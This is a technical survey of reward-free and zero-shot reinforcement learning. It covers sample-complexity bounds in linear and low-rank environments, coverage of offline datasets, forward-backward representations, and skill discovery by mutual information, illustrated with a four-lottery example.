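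Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, lowered the leading term to $d^2H^5/\varepsilon^2$. They sort feature directions into groups so that no policy reaches group $i$ with probability above $2^{1-i}$. Each visit to group $i$ may take about $2^i$ episodes, but errors there matter less. The agent can tolerate errors $2^i$ times larger, so it needs only $1/4^i$ as many visits. The number of episodes needed therefore halves from each group to the next, and the sum over groups stays bounded. Their bound also has a lower-order term, $d^{9/2}H^6/\varepsilon$. If we ignore constants and logarithms, their bound is smaller than Wang's only when $\varepsilon$ is below $d^{-3/2}$, or about 0.003 for 50 features.

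Wagenmaker and colleagues also show that an agent that knows its reward from the start needs at least $d^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes in the worst linear environment. Hiding the reward therefore doesn't make the number of episodes grow faster with $d$, whereas in finite environments it multiplies the number by a factor of $S$. In the proof, the agent can pick any direction in $d$-dimensional space, and it succeeds slightly more often the closer its choice is to a hidden direction. Knowing the task doesn't let the agent ignore any of the $d$ coordinates, because all of them affect how often it succeeds.

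Preparing for every reward can still take many samples in a linear environment. A finite environment is a linear one with $d = SA$, and with few actions its reward-free bound of $S^2A$ is about $d^2$. The gap between reward-free and single-reward learning closes because a single reward can be harder to learn in the worst linear environment than in any finite one with the same $d$. This comparison ignores powers of $H$, and the two bounds still differ by a factor of $H^3$.

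Both theorems also narrow "any reward" to rewards that are linear in $\phi$, a family with only $d$ dimensions per step. Wagenmaker and colleagues remark that their method can handle other rewards if the planner can look up the reward of every state-action pair, not only those in its records. *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) drops the restriction to linear rewards in a different model, where the transition probabilities are an unknown weighted sum of $d$ known ones. In that model, some environments require at least $H^2d/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

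### Good features for values are not enough

Features that predict how good each action is would be easier to find than features that describe all transitions. The optimal value of action $a$ in state $s$ is the return from taking $a$ and acting optimally afterwards. Wang and colleagues prove that if only these values are linear in $\phi$, preparing for an unknown reward can take on the order of $2^H$ episodes, even in a deterministic environment.

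Wang and colleagues' environment is a tree in which the agent goes left or right at each step. At the last branching level there are $2^{H-2}$ combinations of state and action, and exactly one leads to a hidden state. There, one of two actions leads to the prize. Wang and colleagues fix the features before choosing the right combination at random, so the features contain no clue about it.

The optimal values are nevertheless linear. A space whose dimension is only polynomial in $H$ can contain exponentially many unit vectors that are almost perpendicular to each other. If the weights at each branching level are half the feature vector of the right pair, that pair gets a value of 0.5 and every other pair gets one close to zero. Wang and colleagues then choose the rewards so that these are exactly the optimal values.

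An agent that explores for fewer than $2^H/100$ episodes has less than a 10% chance of finding the hidden state. The reward, once given, may reveal the path to that state, but not which of the two actions to take there. Unless the agent found the state while exploring, it has to guess, so its overall chance of success is at most 60%. With $H = 50$, this limit holds for up to about 11 trillion episodes.

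If the agent knows the reward while it explores, it needs only polynomially many episodes in deterministic environments like this one. The same is true without the reward if the agent has a simulator it can start from any state, because it can then try both actions in the hidden state directly. The problem is hard when the agent has to reach the hidden state without knowing that it matters for the reward.

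A linear transition model rules this environment out because it would need a vector $\nu$ that is perpendicular to the features of every wrong pair but not to those of the right one. There are exponentially many wrong pairs and few dimensions, so the wrong pairs' features will normally span the whole space, and only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them. Features that suffice for learning one known task may therefore be useless for preparing for an unknown one, unless they also describe where actions lead.

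### Learning the features too

In the low-rank model, the transitions factor as before, but the agent doesn't know $\phi$, only a set $\Phi$ of candidates that contains it. *On the Statistical Efficiency of Reward-Free Exploration in Non-Linear RL* (Chen, Modi and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that explores in this model by treating the reward as zero everywhere.

The agent starts with a large set of candidate value functions. Every true return is zero, so a candidate that predicts a high return must be wrong somewhere. The agent follows the policy of the candidate that predicts the highest return, finds a step where that candidate's predictions are inconsistent with what happens next, and collects data there. It then discards every candidate whose predictions are inconsistent with these data. It stops when no remaining candidate predicts a return much above zero, and keeps all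 the datasets.

Once the real reward arrives, the agent uses the same datasets to test value functions for that reward. Chen and colleagues show that if such a function is badly wrong, there is a matching function for zero reward that makes the same error and predicts a high return. The agent has already discarded that function, and the dataset that exposed it also exposes the new one. This takes about

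$$\frac{A\,\big(H^8d^3\log|\Phi| + H^5d^2 d_R\big)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, where $d_R$ measures the size of the class of possible rewards. A million candidate feature maps multiply the first term by only about 14. Earlier work by Modi and colleagues needed every feature direction to be reachable with some minimum probability, and Chen and colleagues remove that condition. The weakness is computing time: the agent has to search the whole set of surviving functions for the most optimistic one, and no efficient way to do this is known in general.

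Chen and colleagues also study linear completeness, an assumption between linear transitions and linear optimal values in strength. It requires that if the values at the next step are linear in the features, so are their expectations one step earlier. With known features, $H^8d^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes suffice. If the agent has to find the features in a candidate set $\Phi$, no algorithm can succeed with a number of episodes polynomial in $d$, $H$ and $\log|\Phi|$, even if it knows the reward and has a simulator.

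### Coverability

Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability*, measure the difficulty of exploring an environment without reference to any features. Coverability compares the occupancy of every policy with the best possible data distribution $\rho$:

$$C = \min_{\rho}\ \max_{\pi,s,a}\ \frac{d_h^\pi(s,a)}{\rho(s,a)}.$$

Suppose the robot in the flat sees its room through a noisy camera, and each of the three rooms can produce a million equally likely images. Trying to visit every state often enough is hopeless, because no policy sees a given image more than once in a million steps on average. But a robot that spends a third of its time in each room sees a given kitchen image once in three million steps, compared with once in a million for a policy that stays in the kitchen, so the ratio is only 3. If a few hidden states generate all the images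 in this way, $C$ is at most the number of hidden states times the number of actions. In a low-rank model, it is at most $dA$.

The agent explores with a mixture $p$ of policies, which it chooses to make the following quantity small:

$$\Psi(p) = \max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\frac{d_h^\pi(s,a)}{d_h^p(s,a) + \alpha\, d_h^\pi(s,a)}\right].$$

The small constant $\alpha$ keeps the ratio finite in places that the mixture never visits. Amortila and colleagues show that the best mixture achieves a value of at most $C$. They also show that, for any error function $g$ with values between 0 and $B$,

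$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[g] \le 2\sqrt{\Psi(p)\,\mathbb{E}_p[g^2]} + \alpha B\,\Psi(p).$$

A value function that fits the collected data well on average therefore also fits well on the states other policies visit. The agent still needs a class of functions that can express the right values, because good coverage alone isn't enough to predict values for images it has never seen.

If the transitions are known, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can find a good mixture by training on a temporary reward that falls as visits accumulate, much like Ridel and Cohen's. For unknown environments with low coverability, Amortila and colleagues give the first algorithms that are efficient in both data and computing time. In their experiments, standard algorithms explored widely with this objective added.

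Whether coverability is low for a robot depends on how much the robot can control. By definition, $\rho$ must add up to 1 and be at least $1/C$ times the highest probability with which any policy can visit each state-action pair. A $\rho$ proportional to these highest probabilities achieves the minimum, so $C$ equals their sum over all pairs. Camera noise adds nothing to the sum, because the million images of a room share the probability of being in that room. Details that the robot can control count in full. If it can put itself into each of $10^{10}$ poses with certainty by a given step, $C$ is at least $10^{10}$, and since $C \le dA$, a low-rank model also needs $d$ to be at least $10^{10}$.

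### The objection from physics

Touati and colleagues object to low-rank transitions on related grounds. A physical system barely changes in one short time step, so the next state is almost the same as the present one. If a robot arm is at the left, the lottery for its next position is over positions at the left. An arm slightly further right needs a slightly different lottery, so a few lotteries aren't enough for all positions.

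Their example is a random walk around a ring of $n$ places. The eigenvalues of its transition matrix are $\cos(2\pi k/n)$, and the rank of a good approximation depends on how many of them are large. Half of them exceed 0.7 in absolute value, so with 100 places a model of rank 10 misses most of the large ones. A real control system moves in much smaller steps, so nearly all the eigenvalues that matter are close to 1.

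The eigenvalues differ much more over longer periods. The successor measure adds up the discounted time spent in each future state, which turns an eigenvalue of $1-\delta$ into about $1/\delta$ when the discount factor is close to 1. Leaving aside the largest, the distinct eigenvalues for the ring of 100 places start at about 507, 127 and 56, and the tenth is about 5. A small model can capture the large ones and lose little, so it learns roughly where the walker will spend its time, though not exactly where it will be next.

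The low-rank assumption also seems too strong. Touati and colleagues prove that if it held exactly, $d$ weighted averages of any reward would determine its value under every policy, and the agent could use them to compute an optimal policy for that reward. For a humanoid robot with $d = 50$, fifty numbers would be enough to describe everything relevant about any task.

In tests by Touati and colleagues, features learned from a low-rank model of one-step transitions did well in mazes but less well on simulated walking and running. Forward-backward representations, which approximate the successor measure, did well on those walking and running tasks. This fits the objection, though Touati and colleagues offer it only as a possible explanation. The theorems still hold, but for a robot that acts many times a second, $d$ may be so large that they guarantee little.

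### Exploring where the predictions disagree

*Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica et al., 2025) proposes a method for such systems. It builds on the forward-backward (FB) representation, in which two networks, $F$ and $B$, represent a family of policies $\pi_z$. Each vector $z$ encodes a reward, and $F(s,a,z)\cdot z$ predicts the return of $\pi_z$ on that reward.

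The agent trains five copies of $F$ on the same data, and treats their disagreement about this return as a measure of what it doesn't know. All five share one $B$. If each had its own, two copies could disagree merely because one had rotated both of its networks, which leaves their inner product unchanged. During exploration the agent does the following:

1. It draws many vectors $z$ at random and computes how much the five predictions of each policy's return differ in the present state.
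2. It follows the policy with the greatest disagreement for 100 steps, then chooses again.
3. It adds the transitions to its data and continues training all the networks.

Armengol Urpí and colleagues tested this on 15 tasks with four simulated bodies and a maze, using ten random seeds each. The agent needed fewer interactions in all five domains than one that picked $z$ at random, and its final scores were similar or better. The advantage was small for the cheetah, which is easy to control and for which random choices of $z$ already worked well. Random actions did badly in every domain. Choosing a new $z$ only once per 1,000-step episode gave worse results, most clearly in the maze and for a one-legged hopper.

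The researchers guided what the agent learned about by giving $B$ only a few quantities, which they picked for each body. For a four-legged robot with 78 state variables, these were the velocity of the torso and how upright it was. Most of the test rewards depend on the same kind of quantity, so the results are little evidence of how well the method handles rewards for, say, the position of one foot. Even a perfect FB representation trained this way would guarantee optimal policies only for rewards that are functions of the chosen quantities.

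Like Wang's algorithm, the method sends the agent where uncertainty is greatest, but it has none of the guarantees. Wang's $u_h$ provably bounds the error, but disagreement between networks doesn't, since five networks trained on the same data can all be wrong in the same way about a room the agent has never entered. Armengol Urpí and colleagues justify their rule with a result that assumes independent Gaussian noise of equal size, an assumption neural networks don't satisfy. They acknowledge that the policy with the greatest disagreement in the current state may not be the one that reduces total uncertainty the most. The method also has no bound on the number of episodes and no test for when to stop, so a designer has to judge from the data whether the agent has seen enough.

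## Judging whether an existing dataset can serve any reward

Often a designer cannot send an agent to explore and must use existing data, such as hospital records or factory logs. The people who produced this data were treating patients or running machines, so they didn't try every option. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) describes real-world datasets as small and homogeneous. The designer has to work out which rewards such a dataset can support.

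### Covering one policy or every policy

Let $\mu(s,a)$ now stand for the share of the dataset that consists of action $a$ in state $s$. The concentrability coefficient of a policy is the largest ratio of its occupancy to the data's:

$$C(\pi) = \max_{s,a} \frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

A coefficient of 100 means the policy visits some pair 100 times as often as it appears in the data. If the policy visits a pair that is missing from the data, the coefficient is infinite.

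For one known reward, a dataset that covers one optimal policy is enough, even if it contains no data about bad policies. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, measure this coverage with a coefficient $C^\star$, which equals 1 if an expert at the task produced the data. Their planner is pessimistic, like those described earlier, and maximises a lower confidence bound on value. For a single choice among actions, its regret after $N$ samples is about $\sqrt{C^\star/N}$, and no method improves on this order when $C^\star$ is at least 2. For episodes of $H$ steps, Li and colleagues cite a bound of about $H^3SC^\star/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, which is also the best possible.

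An agent that has to handle any reward needs much more, and the occupancy polytope shows why. For a fixed pair, the ratio $d_\pi(s,a)/\mu(s,a)$ is linear in the occupancy, so it is largest at a corner. Every corner is the only optimum for some reward. Some reward therefore makes the worst-covered policy the one that the agent needs:

$$\max_r C^\star(r) = \max_\pi C(\pi).$$

Covering the best policy for every reward is thus the same as covering every policy. If the later rewards come from a limited family, the dataset only needs to cover the policies that are optimal for some reward in that family.

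### What ten tries of D can show

Suppose a log of the four lotteries contains 1,000 episodes, with 330 tries each of A, B and C but only 10 of D. The coefficient $C^\star$ is about 3 for a reward under which A, B or C is best, and 100 for "avoid z", under which D is best. Ignoring constants, $\sqrt{C^\star/N}$ is 0.06 in the first case and 0.32 in the second.

A planner that treats the logged frequencies as the true probabilities can easily go wrong. The chance that D ends in z at least once in ten tries is $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18%. If that happens, D's estimated risk is at least 10%, while the estimates for A and B are close to their true 5%, so the planner picks A or B.

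The other 82% of the time, the log contains no z for D and the planner correctly picks it, but only by luck. If D's true risk were 10%, ten tries would still produce no z about 35% of the time, and the planner would make the same choice.

A cautious planner avoids that mistake but never finds D. Ten tries of D without a z are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a risk of up to 26%, whereas 330 tries of A put its risk below about 7.5%. D would need nearly 40 tries without a z for its upper bound to fall below A's.

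Imitation doesn't help with arbitrary rewards either. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that if the best action makes up more than half of the log, picking the most frequent action fails with a probability that shrinks exponentially in $N$. But only one action can make up more than half of a log, so this works only for rewards under which that action is best.

### Reusing one dataset for many rewards

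Yin and Wang (2021), in *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much data reuse requires when the transition probabilities are the same at every step. They write $d_m$ for the smallest share of any pair in the data and require the data to include every state that some policy can reach. Up to logarithms, the leading terms are:

- $H^2/(d_m\varepsilon^2)$ episodes for one reward;
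- $H^2\log K/(d_m\varepsilon^2)$ for $K$ rewards fixed in advance;
- $H^2S/(d_m\varepsilon^2)$ for every reward at once.

In the earlier environment with 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, perfectly even data give $d_m = 1/80$. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the leading term is 32,000 episodes for one reward and 640,000 for all rewards. A thousand fixed rewards need only about 1.7 times as many episodes as one, if the permitted chance of failure is 5%. The lower-order terms add about 226,000 episodes for one reward and 320,000 for all, so covering all rewards takes about 3.7 times as many episodes in total as covering one, rather than 20 times. Uneven data increase all these episode counts, by a factor of ten if the rarest state-action pair is ten times rarer.

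The extra factor of $S$ has the same cause as in exploration, but Yin and Wang show that it also appears when there is only one reward and the designer wants to predict the return of every policy. Suppose that in each state at the last step, one action gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0. Choosing a policy then determines which states give a reward, so predicting the return of every policy is as hard as handling every reward of 0 or 1 on the states. Finding a good policy for one reward is easier, because it requires accurate predictions only for policies near the best.

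### When good coverage is not enough

These bounds depend on the number of states, which is too large for them to be useful when the states are images. Guarantees for an agent that generalises with a neural network need a further assumption about what the network can represent. The mildest is realizability, which means that the set of candidate value functions contains the correct one.

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) prove in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that coverage and realizability together are not enough. Their environments have two actions and an all-policy coefficient of at most 16, and every policy's true value function is one of only two candidates. Even so, any algorithm with fewer than on the order of $S^{1/3}$ samples, where $S$ is the number of states, has regret in some environment that is a constant fraction of the largest possible return. For the 10-by-10-pixel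 black-and-white images, with $10^{30}$ states, that is about ten billion samples.

The difficulty comes from too much coverage. The data include states that no policy can reach in the actual environment, but that some policy could reach in another environment that fits the candidates equally well. These extra states create misleading correlations, so the learner needs an enormous number of samples to work out which transitions matter.

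Real logs contain only states that somebody reached. Foster and colleagues prove a second theorem for such data, in which a state may be common at one time step and unreachable at another. The number of samples needed is at least about the smallest of $S^{1/3}$, $2^{C/32}$ and $2^{1/(1-\gamma)}$, where $C$ is the permitted coefficient. This rules out a general guarantee whose sample requirement grows only polynomially with $C$ and the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$. But at $C = 64$, the smallest value that the theorem allows, $2^{C/32}$ is only 4, so the theorem doesn't show that well-covered data are hard to use.

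Most positive results instead assume completeness, which generalizes the linear completeness described earlier. It means that planning one step backwards from any candidate function gives another candidate. With completeness and all-policy coverage, the number of samples needed depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, not on $S$. A larger network doesn't necessarily help, because adding a single function to the candidate set can break completeness. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) avoids both assumptions by also learning the ratio between the policy's occupancy and the data's, but only for one known reward. Arbitrary rewards again require all-policy coverage, by the polytope argument.

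### Relabelling exploratory data

Transitions don't depend on the reward, so anyone with a new reward function can compute the reward for each record in an old log and train on the result. Lambert, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenges of Exploration for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this works only if the recorded observations determine the reward. For example, a log of joint angles can't be used to train for a reward that depends on how much noise the robot made.

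In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) tested relabelling on simulated bodies in the ExORL benchmark. They collected data without a reward using nine methods, usually a million transitions each, then relabelled the data with each task's reward and ran five learning algorithms with ten random seeds. One of the five, TD3, is a standard algorithm with no safeguard against actions missing from the data, yet it usually beat three algorithms designed for fixed datasets. This suggests that varied data reduce the need for such safeguards.

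For comparison, they recorded a TD3 agent while it learned to make a two-legged walker stand. Across standing, walking, running and flipping, TD3 trained on exploratory data scored 106% higher on average than TD3 trained on these recordings. The recordings were good for standing but didn't transfer well to the other tasks.

Not all of the log needs to be exploratory. When Yarats and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data and kept the total at a million transitions, TD3 did almost as well on new tasks with 25% exploratory data as with 100%. The concentrability coefficient may explain this. Each state-action pair's share of the 25% mixture is at least a quarter of its share of the exploratory data, so no policy's coefficient can be more than four times what it would be with exploratory data alone.

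Exploration also failed on some tasks. For a robot arm that had to reach a target, random actions gave better data than all eight exploration methods, which had sent the arm outside its workspace. For a running cheetah, no dataset led to a near-optimal policy, probably because the data contained too little fast running. More data helped the walker, but on its running task the gains were levelling off by ten million transitions, before the policy was optimal. All the tests used a few standard rewards for each body, so they show that one dataset can serve several sensible tasks, but not that it can serve any reward.

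### Small and narrow datasets

TD3 had the reward while it learned from these logs, but a forward-backward representation has to learn from them before the reward is known. Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023) found in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* that this method does badly when data are scarce. The method updates its predictions using the value of the best action in the next state. If the data don't include some action in that state, the network may greatly overestimate that action's value, and no record corrects the error. The policy then chooses that action, and the error spreads to earlier states. As Jeen and colleagues reduced the data, predicted returns rose while actual returns stayed low.

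One test used a maze dataset with every leftward action deleted. The remaining data was still enough to reach both goals, but the ordinary FB agent reached neither, while a cautious version, VC-FB, reached both. During training, VC-FB lowers the predicted return of actions outside the data for many reward vectors $z$ at once. Another version, MC-FB, instead lowers the predicted time spent in future states after those actions.

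Jeen and colleagues then cut three ExORL datasets to 100,000 transitions and tested 17 tasks in four domains. The average score, excluding the top and bottom quarters, was 99 for FB, 136 for MC-FB and 148 for VC-FB. VC-FB scored 20% higher than CQL, a cautious method trained separately on each task with that task's reward. But ordinary FB scored 256 on the full datasets, so VC-FB's caution recovered only about a third of the score lost by cutting the data.

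The results were worse on data from agents pursuing a single task. Although the test used that same task, FB reached only 10% of CQL's score and VC-FB about 68%.

Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025) propose BREEZE in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*. BREEZE estimates the value of the next state using only actions from the data. It also has different networks for $F$ and $B$ and a more flexible policy network, which can represent several good actions in the same state. On subsets of 100,000 transitions, BREEZE scored higher than FB, VC-FB and MC-FB in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and body.

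Their results also cast doubt on the claim that VC-FB is harmless when data are plentiful. Jeen and colleagues measured a small gain on full datasets, from 256 to 267. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, VC-FB scored below FB in 10 of 12 combinations, though many of the differences were smaller than the spread between random seeds.

The choice of data mattered at least as much as the choice of method. These are Zheng and colleagues' scores on full datasets from four exploration methods:

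| Exploration method | Walker, FB | Walker, BREEZE | Quadruped, FB | Quadruped, BREEZE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 661 | 693 | 671 | 725 |
| APS | 517 | 637 | 668 | 698 |
| PROTO | 650 | 663 | 222 | 389 |
| DIAYN | 338 | 463 | 562 | 666 |

PROTO's data were nearly the best for the walker with FB and by far the worst for the four-legged robot. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because Zheng and colleagues report the best score from each training run. A designer who doesn't yet know the reward can't use the score to choose when to stop training.

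### Checks before relying on a dataset

The simplest check is to count how often each state-action pair occurs. Counting outcomes alone isn't enough, because they look almost perfectly even in the log with ten tries of D. A designer who looks for the smallest count should also list the pairs that never occur, since Yin and Wang define $d_m$ only over pairs with a positive share, so it doesn't show whether any are missing.

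Counts don't show which rare pairs matter to some policy, but an ordinary planner can identify them. The designer gives each pair a temporary reward of one divided by the sum of its share of the data and a small constant, then looks for the policy with the highest return. That return is approximately the policy's total ratio of occupancy to data. Li and colleagues use this calculation while designing their exploration, and stop once no policy scores above $2SAH$, twice the limit that ideal data satisfy. In the lottery log, D scores about 100, compared with 4 for every action in a balanced log. The search also identifies what to collect next. However, it relies on transitions estimated from the same data, so it can't find a route through a door that nobody in the log opened. It also measures proportions, not the amount of data, so a tiny dataset can get a good score.

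With a simulator, the designer can relabel the data for a range of rewards, train a policy on each and measure its return. Jeen and colleagues ranked their datasets by TD3's score in a maze because no unambiguous measure of dataset quality exists, and they acknowledge that the score is an imperfect substitute. The table above shows how poorly a ranking for one body can apply to another. Random rewards are also a poor test, because a suite of twenty has a 63% chance of including none that needs D. Adding rewards chosen to favour the rarest actions makes the test better. Without a simulator, the designer has to estimate each policy's return from the log, and the same gaps in the data affect those estimates.

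Another test is to resample the log at random, with replacement, and plan again. If D ended in z once in its ten tries, about 37% of the resampled logs leave that episode out and the planner switches to D, which shows the designer that the choice is fragile. But if D never ended in z, no resampled log contains that outcome either. The planner then picks D almost every time, and the choice looks certain even though a risk of 26% is consistent with the data.

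Checking the trained model can also reveal problems. A successor measure can't be negative, and its total over all future states must be $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 50 for $\gamma = 0.98$. For an FB representation, the inner product of $F$ and $B$ should therefore average 50 over states drawn from the data. Zheng and colleagues found many negative values and enormous magnitudes in FB, and MC-FB only partly corrected them. Such values prove that the model is wrong, but a wrong model can still pass both tests, for example by predicting that the robot will stay where it is forever.

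## Skills learned by mutual information: a good starting point, not a full set

Even with good data, an agent may need a long time to plan once the reward is specified. To respond faster, it has to prepare policies in advance, but it can't store one for every reward. One option is to learn a few policies, called skills, that behave as differently from one another as possible, hoping that one will suit the reward or at least be a good place to start learning.

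### What the agent maximises

At the start of each episode, the agent draws a label $z$ with probability $p(z)$ and follows the policy for that label to the end. Let $d_z(s)$ be skill $z$'s occupancy of state $s$, and $\bar d = \sum_z p(z)\,d_z$ the average over skills. The agent chooses its skills to maximise the mutual information between states and labels:

$$I(s;z) = \sum_z p(z)\,\mathrm{KL}(d_z\,\|\,\bar d), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}.$$

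The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, in nats if we use natural logarithms. It is zero only if the two distributions are equal, and swapping them usually changes its value. Mutual information is how much an observer learns about the label, on average, from seeing one visited state. The observer learns nothing if all skills visit the same states equally often. If there are three equally likely skills and each visits only its own state, the observer can always identify the skill, and the mutual information is $\log 3$, or about 1.1 nats.

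*Diversity is All You Need* (2018) introduced DIAYN, a well-known method of this kind. As *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) explains, the exact probability of a label given a state is intractable, so DIAYN trains a second network, $q(z \mid s)$, to guess the label. Each skill is trained on its own temporary reward, $\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$, which is high in states that make the skill's label easy to guess.

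Eysenbach and colleagues analyse an idealised version in which every possible policy has its own label $z$, so learning only means choosing the probabilities $p(z)$. Almost all policies get probability zero, and the rest are the skills. The analysis assumes that the agent finds the exact maximum and that its network can represent any policy. A real network may not be able to represent some policies, which would leave holes in the occupancy polytope.

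### Every skill is at a corner

The mutual information also equals the entropy of the average occupancy minus the average entropy of the skills:

$$I(s;z) = H(\bar d) - \sum_z p(z)\,H(d_z), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_s p(s)\log p(s).$$

If a skill is not at a corner of the polytope, its occupancy is a mixture of corners, and the agent can replace the skill with those corners in the same proportions. The average $\bar d$ stays the same. But a mixture of different distributions always has more entropy than its parts have on average, so the second term falls and the mutual information rises. For example, a skill that tosses a coin between actions A and B has an entropy of 0.857 nats, whereas A and B have 0.394 each. At the maximum, therefore, every skill is at a corner and is the best policy for some reward.

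All skills are also equally far from their average. If the agent moves a small probability $\delta$ from skill $z_1$ to skill $z_2$, the mutual information changes by about

$$\delta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(d_{z_2}\,\|\,\bar d) - \mathrm{KL}(d_{z_1}\,\|\,\bar d)\big].$$

If a policy were further from the average than a skill in use, the agent could increase the mutual information by shifting probability to that policy. The shift also moves the average, but this has no first-order effect on the mutual information. So at the maximum, all skills in use are the same distance from the average, and no other policy is further away. The mutual information is an average of these distances, so it equals the common distance.

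*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) extends both results to continuous states, provided the maximum is finite and some set of skills attains it. It also proves that the average occupancy at the maximum is unique.

### At most one skill per state

Let $|S|$ and $|A|$ be the numbers of states and actions. The entries of the average occupancy sum to 1, so only $|S|-1$ of them are free. The common distance is one more unknown, making $|S|$ in total. Each skill adds an equation that sets its distance from the average equal to the common distance. With $|S|$ skills there are as many equations as unknowns, so another corner could satisfy its equation only by coincidence. Eysenbach and colleagues assume this doesn't happen and conclude that there are at most $|S|$ distinct skills. There can be fewer, as in one of their three-state examples, which has only two.

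The polytope can have as many as $|A|^{|S|}$ corners. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is about a million, and the agent learns at most ten of them. Adding labels doesn't help, because a method with a thousand labels, or a continuous range of them, learns copies of the same few skills.

If the coincidence does occur, some good and bad sets score equally well on the objective. *Task Adaptation from Skills* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives a three-state example in which five corners are equally far from the average. A well-spread set of three corners has the same mutual information as a set in which two of the three are very close together. Yang and colleagues propose a second score that favours the well-spread set. It measures how much the state reveals about whether a given skill is running, and takes the lowest value over all skills. They connect this score to an upper bound on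 how much adaptation a new task requires, but the bound depends on the shape of the undiscovered part of the polytope, which the agent can't know in advance.

### The action that gets probability zero

In the four-lottery example, suppose the agent gives A, B and C a probability of one third each. The average occupancy is then one third in each of x, y and z.

| Action | Probability | KL from the average (nats) | Return for "avoid z" |
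|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 0.704 | 0.95 |
| B | 1/3 | 0.704 | 0.95 |
| C | 1/3 | 0.704 | 0.10 |
| D | 0 | 0.321 | 0.98 |

To check that no other choice is better, we can use an identity that holds for any distribution $q$ over states:

$$\sum_z p(z)\,\mathrm{KL}(d_z\,\|\,q) = I(s;z) + \mathrm{KL}(\bar d\,\|\,q).$$

Let $q$ be the even distribution over x, y and z. Every action is within 0.704 nats of $q$, so the left side is at most 0.704 whatever probabilities the agent chooses, and so is the mutual information. Giving D a probability of 10%, and A, B and C 30% each, lowers the mutual information to 0.664.

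When the reward turns out to be "avoid z", the best available skills are A and B, which both end in z 5% of the time, although 2% was possible. The agent knew all the probabilities and reached the exact maximum of its objective, so more data or training would not have led it to learn D. It didn't learn D because an observer who sees x can't tell whether D or A is running.

DIAYN fixes the number of labels and draws each with equal probability. With four labels, using A twice gives 0.661 nats, more than the 0.594 from using A, B, C and D once each, so the fourth label becomes a copy. This is still below the maximum of 0.704. Ji and colleagues prove that, in general, equal probabilities on a finite set of labels can put the true maximum out of reach. They show that drawing the label uniformly from a continuous range avoids this problem, because the agent can give each skill as large a part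 of the range as it needs. In the lotteries, this would reach 0.704 but still leave out D.

### Finding every corner

The missing task is to find the smallest set of policies that includes at least one at every corner. Eysenbach and colleagues call this the vertex discovery problem. They knew of no tractable algorithm that solves it exactly, and they show that two simple changes don't help.

Including the agent's actions in the mutual information raises the limit to $|S| \cdot |A|$ skills. In the paper's example, though, the extra skills differ only in their actions and reach no new corners of the state polytope, so the versions with and without actions both find three of the six corners. Another approach is to learn the best policy for reaching each state-action pair. This fails on a reward for being in either of two states, because the best policy for that reward may differ from the best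 policy for each state alone. In the lotteries, rewarding one outcome at a time never produces D.

Yang and colleagues propose an algorithm, PWSEP, that in theory finds all the corners. It adds one policy at a time, and *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the quantity that the new policy $\pi$ maximises:

$$\min_{\lambda}\; W\Big(d_\pi,\; \sum_j \lambda_j d_{z_j}\Big).$$

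The $\lambda_j$ are the weights of a mixture of the skills found so far. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least total distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. A policy that mixes earlier skills scores zero, so the algorithm looks for new skills rather than recognisable ones. After A, B and C, it finds D, which is 0.03 from their nearest mixture if any two different outcomes are a distance of 1 apart.

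That 0.03 is also the worst-case regret of storing only A, B and C, for rewards between 0 and 1. Regret and distance are always equal under this choice of distance, because the distance from a policy to its nearest mixture is the most by which the policy can beat all stored skills on a single reward in that range. So if an agent stops when no policy is further than $\varepsilon$ from its nearest mixture, its worst-case regret is at most $\varepsilon$ over all state rewards between 0 and 1.

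The search is difficult because the distance is a convex function of the occupancy, and maximising a convex function over a polytope can leave the search stuck at a vertex that is not the furthest. A full set may also be exponentially large. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) shows that vertex discovery is equivalent to finding a set of policies that covers all weighted sums of features, with one feature for every state, so methods for building such sets apply here too.

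### The best starting point

Skills that don't include the best policy may still help the agent learn it. Eysenbach and colleagues prove a sense in which they provide the best possible start. Let $\mathcal{K}$ be the occupancy polytope. The agent starts from an occupancy $d_0$, receives a reward $r$ and moves to a new occupancy $d$. It pays for its remaining regret and for the distance it has moved:

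$$L(d_0, r) = \min_{d \in \mathcal{K}}\Big[\underbrace{\max_{d' \in \mathcal{K}} d' \cdot r - d \cdot r}_{\text{regret}} + \mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,d_0)\Big].$$

The theorem states that

$$\min_{d_0 \in \mathcal{K}}\; \max_r\; L(d_0, r) = \max_{p(z)} I(s;z),$$

and that the best $d_0$ is the average occupancy $\bar d$ of the skills. The agent can produce this occupancy by drawing a skill at random in each episode. Mutual information pushes the skills apart, but the same process puts their average as close as possible to the furthest policy, much as a town might place a fire station to minimise the distance to the most remote house.

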